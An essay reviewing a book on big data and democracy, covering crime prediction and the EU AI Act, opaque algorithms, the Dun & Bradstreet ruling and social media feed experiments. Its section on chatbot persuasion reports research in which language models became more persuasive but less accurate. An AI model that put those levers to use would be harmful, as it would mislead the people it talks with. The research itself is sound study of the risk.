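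The condition about false positives becomes harder to meet as the database grows. Suppose a degraded sample yields only a partial profile, which one unrelated person in a million would match by chance. Searching 5 million profiles would then produce about 5 false matches, and searching all 65 million people would produce about 65. The airport comparison also leaves out time. An airport check is over in minutes, while a database would still exist if a less liberal government took office. Sorell mentions a possible illiberal future UK, but only as a reason to reform arrests.

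Sorell's subtitle is "DNA Matching vs Crime Prediction", but he gives prediction only a few sentences, mostly to say that its algorithms rest on questionable assumptions. The contrast deserved more space. A DNA match is evidence about a past event, and a suspect can dispute it with other evidence. A prediction that a particular man will commit a burglary is about an event that may never happen, and he cannot prove that he would not have done it.

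The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The law firm Wiggin gives the example of a police system that relies only on people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban has been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

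The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover all crime prediction. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* reports that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude predictions about places from the ban. Police can still use past burglaries to forecast where the next ones will occur, which is the example Sorell opens with. The ban also excludes systems that help officers assess verifiable facts directly linked to a crime, although these count as "high-risk" and carry extra duties. A police force might argue that adding one such fact to a profile takes its system outside the ban, so the ban's reach depends heavily on how courts read "solely". The Act does not bind the British police, whose database Sorell defends.

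The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists new prohibitions on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, neither of which concerns crime prediction. The amendments also postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Police tools that the ban doesn't cover may therefore operate for longer without those safeguards.

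### Algorithms that nobody can explain

Two chapters are about whether a democracy should let algorithms make decisions that nobody can explain. In *Trust and Algorithmic Opacity*, Steve McKinlay of the Wellington Institute of Technology discusses software that informs decisions about parole, welfare and children at risk. He draws on Jenna Burrell's account of why such software is opaque: a company may keep it secret, the people looking at it may lack the technical training, or machine learning may have made it too complex for anyone to follow. Disclosure would end the secrecy and education would fix the lack of training, so McKinlay concentrates on complexity.

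McKinlay has in mind neural networks, which pass information through hidden layers of connected nodes. Training changes the network's weights without a programmer choosing them. Developers can describe the design and the training data and report how often the network is right, but they cannot say exactly why it gave one person a particular score. McKinlay calls this epistemic opacity, a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is epistemically opaque to people who cannot know all of its relevant steps. McKinlay's example is AlphaGo, Google's program for playing the board game Go, whose 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol baffled expert players.

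McKinlay argues that trusting someone means giving up some control in the belief that they will honour their commitments. In his view, people can trust an algorithm in this sense only if they have full access to the evidence behind its decisions. A probation officer who opposes a prisoner's release can give reasons, which the prisoner can dispute, but an opaque program gives only a score. If a hiring system rates one candidate at 85 per cent and another at 2 per cent, both scores need an explanation. McKinlay allows that people might still have confidence that an opaque system works within agreed limits, but he regards this as less than trust.

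This standard is far stricter than the one people apply to each other. McKinlay admits that nobody can fully explain human behaviour either, and that people find other grounds for trusting one another. A probation officer's stated reasons may not be his real ones, and hardly anyone could trust him if trust required full access to the evidence.

In *Opacity, Big Data, Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Democratic Processes*, Ramón Alvarado of the University of Oregon begins by separating general opacity from essential opacity, a distinction that McKinlay's argument depends on. A car engine is an example of general opacity, since most drivers don't understand it, but a mechanic does and a driver could learn. A process is essentially opaque if people could never know all of its relevant steps, however much they studied. General opacity is a smaller problem because people can rely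 on somebody who does understand.

One source of opacity is what ethicists call the "many hands" problem, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to a result. If a voting machine miscounts and several companies wrote parts of its software, investigators may struggle to find out which component failed, let alone who is to blame. Tiny rounding errors in different components can also build up without anyone knowing where they began. Machine learning makes the problem worse because a system may run thousands of substantially different models and find statistical patterns that people cannot interpret.

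Alvarado argues that testing the code doesn't solve this, using a calculation by John Symons and Jack Horner. About one line in ten of a typical program is a branch, where the program can go either of two ways. A program of 1,000 lines therefore has about 100 branches and up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, or roughly 10³⁰. Testing them all at a trillion paths a second would take about 40 billion years. Checking a random sample of lines wouldn't work either, because many software errors come from the design and are connected to each other rather than occurring at random, and one wrong punctuation mark can be catastrophic.

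These arguments show that nobody can verify a large program by running every path, but engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. In 2009, researchers did this for the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code. Such proofs take a lot of work, and they don't establish that the specification itself is correct. Alvarado concedes that path complexity may not apply directly to machine learning, although it does apply to most of the software underneath it.

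### Trusting what one does not understand

Both chapters face the objection that people rightly rely on many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Patients trust thermometers and surgeons because of their track records, and AlphaGo won the game in which it made its baffling move. McKinlay mentions but doesn't answer the related question of whether scientists must understand their instruments to judge how accurate they are.

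Alvarado can reply that opaque software lacks a good record because nobody can establish its error rate. But he is too pessimistic about voting machines, his own example, because officials can count a random sample of paper ballots by hand and compare the result with the machine's. This works even if errors are spread randomly through the code, since the officials are sampling ballots rather than lines of code. Alvarado's warning stands for machines that leave no paper record, so his argument supports using paper ballots more than it supports distrusting all software that nobody can read.

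A program's track record is harder to establish for parole decisions, because the board learns only about errors among the people it releases. If the program wrongly predicts that a prisoner will reoffend and the board refuses to release him, nobody discovers the mistake.

McKinlay could reply differently, because he asks what remedy people have when a faulty result ruins their lives. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time will still get 5,000 cases in 100,000 wrong, and its overall accuracy gives the people affected no grounds for an appeal. Nor can a family refuse a child-protection inquiry as a patient can refuse aspirin. This reply survives the objection about instruments, but it supports a more modest demand than McKinlay's, which is that people get enough information to contest a decision. That may be much less than a full account of how the network works.

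The Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, came to a similar view in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. Its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile operator had turned a customer away because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

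The Court of Justice answered that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm alone would not be enough. The firm could instead tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

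A firm can often work out how different data would have changed a result by running its model again with altered inputs, even if nobody can interpret the network's hidden layers. Some useful explanations are therefore possible despite epistemic opacity, though McKinlay's stricter standard might suggest otherwise. But an applicant might learn from such an explanation that she would have passed with a different address, and still not know whether her address should count at all.

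The EU may yet change the law behind this ruling. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on a set of data protection reforms (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and now has to negotiate with the European Parliament. Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (November 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's original proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used GDPR requests for their data to defend their rights at work. The changes were still only planned in November, so the Court's interpretation continued to apply.

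## What observation and experiments show about online influence

Two chapters of the book describe what people post or see on social media, but this kind of observation cannot establish that the content changed any voter's mind. Randomised experiments can, and researchers have run several large ones since the book came out.

### Twitter in the 2017 German election

In *Twitter and Electoral Bias*, Wulf Loh, Anne Suphan and Christopher Zirnig start from three things a democracy must do. It must aggregate people's interests or their beliefs about the common good. It must control those in power through the media, protest and civil society. It must integrate its citizens socially, so that they have enough solidarity to obey the law and accept compromises. All three require citizens to take part, and for that they need public spheres, the places and media where they discuss politics independently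 of the state.

Many people hoped that the internet would unite separate public spheres. Loh, Suphan and Zirnig think it mostly replaced old divisions with new ones, which they call digital divides. The first-order divide, in access, separates people who have the equipment, connection and skills to go online from people who don't. The second-order divide, in use, separates people who post and argue about politics from those who only read or never look. In Germany, 81 per cent of people used the internet but only 51 per cent used any social media, and only about a third of Twitter's users participated actively. Because education and income affect both access and use, the people debating on Twitter were not representative of voters.

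The chapter's evidence on the election comes from other researchers. One team examined 33,481 Twitter accounts during a 2017 state election in North Rhine-Westphalia and classed only 61 of them, about 0.2 per cent, as social bots, which are automated accounts that imitate people. In the general election, only 5 per cent of tweets with the hashtag #btw2017 were original posts with political content, and most of the rest were retweets, replies and quotations. Election tweets peaked during the television debate between Angela Merkel and Martin Schulz. The most retweeted post that evening linked to a newspaper article about the candidates' contradictions. Right-wing activists tried to replace the debate's hashtag with one that meant "traitor duel", but gave up after about an hour.

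Loh, Suphan and Zirnig conclude that bots mattered little, that television and newspapers still set the agenda, and that Twitter did not represent public opinion. The last conclusion is well supported, including by their own figures. In January 2018 the far-right AfD had about 386,000 followers and fans across social media, more than twice as many as the centre-left SPD. But in the election a few months earlier, the AfD had won 12.6 per cent of the vote and the SPD 20.5 per cent.

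They also claim, much less convincingly, that topics on Twitter often "diverge wildly" from those in other public spheres. On their example day, 20 June 2017, the top three topics were the economy, taxes and the European Union in traditional media online, and taxes, the economy and terrorism on social media, so two of the three were the same. Their other example is the outrage over a Christian Democrat's tweet about people with three jobs, which they say hardly any other media covered. One incident is weak evidence of a general gap, and such a gap is hard to reconcile with their finding that events on television drove the debate on Twitter.

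All these figures measure activity, and none of the studies tested whether it changed beliefs or votes. The chapter reports that junk news made up roughly 20 per cent of the political news and information on German Twitter, and infers that misinformation is a bigger problem than bots. Misinformation is certainly more common, but a large volume of it might persuade nobody, and even a few dozen bots could in principle reach many people.

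### Echo chambers and fifteen Danish politicians

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned about online echo chambers in his 2001 book *Republic.com*. An echo chamber is a social space that people partly choose for themselves and in which they mostly meet views like their own. The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for the selection of content that algorithms make for each user, who usually neither sees the selection happen nor chooses it. Sunstein feared that citizens would lose the common experiences they need to deliberate, and Pariser feared that they would mistake their own beliefs for objective truth.

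Thorsten Brønholt looked for both in *Gated Communities of the Digitised Mind*, a chapter based on his master's research at the University of Copenhagen. He interviewed fifteen politicians from four ideologically distant Danish parties: the Alternative, the Red–Green Alliance, Liberal Alliance and the Danish People's Party. He collected screenshots of their Facebook and Twitter feeds and ran the same ten searches for potentially contentious terms on each politician's own device.

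Brønholt found that he could easily tell a politician's party from the feed, even after anonymising it. The Google results differed somewhat from person to person, but not along party lines, and he calls the filtering negligible. The feeds also overlapped in ways he had not expected from either theory. The two left-wing parties had content in common, two politicians saw the same posts about historic buildings in Copenhagen, and several saw pictures of the same Copenhagen sunrise.

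Brønholt proposes "gated communities of the digitised mind" to explain this mixture. Most users belong to several overlapping echo chambers, some political and some not. An algorithm compares users' recorded behaviour, and the more similar two users are, the more likely it is to show one what held the other's attention. A user might enter a community by accident, perhaps because a cat distracted him while an advertisement was on the screen. If he responds to the similar content that follows, the algorithm shows him more of it, and outside material gradually comes to seem foreign. Brønholt worries most about small, mistrustful communities, such as white supremacists, whose members may come to believe that most people similar to them share their views.

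Brønholt cannot tell from the feeds whether algorithms made them partisan. Politicians follow their colleagues, their party and its supporters as part of their job, so their feeds would probably be partisan even if the platforms showed every post in chronological order. To separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choices, he would have needed to compare each feed with an unfiltered feed from the same accounts. He also concedes that few users are as defined by politics as politicians are. The Google searches avoid part of this problem because everyone entered the same words, and he found almost no evidence of filtering in those results.

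Most Facebook users in one study saw little from political opponents, but they also saw little about politics. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured what active adult users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4 per cent of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7 per cent from sources that leaned the other way. About one user in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of what the median user saw, and news 6.7 per cent.

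### Reminding people to vote

The earliest of the large experiments, reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012), was about voter turnout. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, the researchers showed about 60 million American Facebook users a reminder to vote, with an "I Voted" button and the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 users saw the reminder without the faces, and a control group of similar size saw no reminder. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

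In his chapter on nudging, Kieron O'Hara reports that voting rose by 2.2 per cent among people whose reminder to vote showed their friends' faces. In the paper reporting the experiment, the rise in actual voting is 0.39 percentage points. O'Hara may have been thinking of the "I Voted" button, which 20.04 per cent of users clicked if they saw the faces and 17.96 per cent if they did not, a difference of 2.08 points. Clicking it was a public claim, which some people evidently made without voting. The reminder without faces had no measurable effect on turnout.

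Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends, a total of 340,000, or about 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). They matched about 15 million users to voting records and found that turnout rose by 0.24 percentage points. Because the control group was only 1 per cent of the sample, they had to adjust for past voting to distinguish this increase from chance.

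These effects are small but could matter in a close race. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Facebook's reminder was neutral and went to nearly everyone, so it does not show that Facebook favoured a party. But a platform that sent reminders only to people it judged likely to support a particular party could add votes to one side without changing anyone's opinion.

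### Changing the feed

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta staff ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The academics controlled the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. In one experiment, Nyhan and colleagues lowered the ranking of posts from like-minded sources for some of 23,377 consenting users. Over three months, such posts made up 36.2 per cent of what these users saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

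Other experiments in the project replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from an institute at George Washington University, users then spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Researchers also showed users fewer reshared posts, and *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that this did not reduce polarisation either.

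These results seemed to be strong evidence against the fear of filter bubbles. However, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that an experiment switching an algorithm off can miss an effect the algorithm has already had. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could also observe the effect of switching the algorithm on.

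People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative on several questions than those who kept the chronological feed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. An index of all the questions on policy and current news moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither change affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

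Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom users followed. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts, and some began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if the users went back to a chronological feed. This resembles the process Brønholt describes, in which a user's response to a suggestion shapes what comes next. It is less like a filter bubble, because the algorithm also raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw, from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent. The changes in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

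The same explanation suits the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook better than the one by Nyhan and colleagues, who directly reduced posts from sources that users already followed. They may simply have missed an influence of the size found on X. The political effects there were between 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 or more.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in November 2025, targeted hostile political posts rather than the whole feed or the share of like-minded sources. The researchers used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic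 practices, and marked those that expressed at least four. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved the marked posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

Users who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than their control group did. Those who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder than their own control group did. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility, which makes two degrees sound dramatic. The survey came just after the experiment, so it cannot show whether the changes lasted, and the lower end of the estimate for fewer hostile posts was only 0.15 degrees.

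*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) extended this approach to Facebook, X and Reddit, testing four ranking systems meant to reduce polarisation and a fifth meant to increase knowledge of the news. The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance and found statistically significant effects on three: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and active time spent there. Support for partisan violence, empathy between groups and political knowledge did not change significantly. Reranking can therefore make people somewhat less hostile, but the other intended benefits are harder to achieve.

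### Persuasion by chatbot

None of these experiments tested messages written for a particular voter, the technique that worries the editors most. The closest evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, were designed to move participants towards a set position. Participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after.

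The effects were much larger than in the feed experiments. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.76 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

To measure the effect of personalisation, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the person they were talking to. In the simplest version, the model received the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. Other versions added nine facts such as age, gender and party, either when training the model or when choosing between its possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no version added more than one point. By comparison, a plain instruction to be as persuasive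 as possible had an effect of 8.34 points.

Giving people more information worked far better. Models told to emphasise facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, while psychological techniques such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Additional training for persuasion also helped, raising the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A campaign could therefore mislead people effectively without knowing anything about them.

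This is strong evidence against the idea that personal data is the main source of persuasive power, though it doesn't rule out every form of micro-targeting. The models did not have personality profiles or years of browsing history, but a participant's own explanation of her view is probably more useful than a personality score inferred from her "likes". The experiment tested only how to argue with a given person, while campaigns use data to decide whom to approach and on which issue. The participants were also paid volunteers giving opinions on issues, and a voter at home may not want to discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes.

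### New heights of effectiveness?

In *An Introduction to Big Data and Democracy*, Macnish and Galliott write that the effectiveness of these techniques "appears to have reached new heights". The experiments available in 2020 gave little support to this claim. The Facebook reminder was no more effective in 2012 than in 2010. O'Hara is more careful in the book's first chapter. He says the effects of covert data techniques are so small that it is unclear whether they changed the results of the Brexit referendum or the 2016 presidential election, but that both votes were so close that nobody can rule it out.

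Persuasion by chatbot fits the editors' description better, but it came later and depends little on personal data. It also does not follow that a chatbot would move an election by 11 points, because shifting everyone a few points on a scale of agreement changes the votes only of people who were already close to switching. In a real campaign, the other side would be arguing too.

The findings on X raise a different concern, which is that a platform's owner could shift political opinion through messages that are all open to scrutiny. A post by a conservative activist on X is public, like the editors' campaign poster, and an opponent can answer it. But other citizens cannot see how often the algorithm shows it or whose posts it displaces, and an archive of political advertisements would not record this either.
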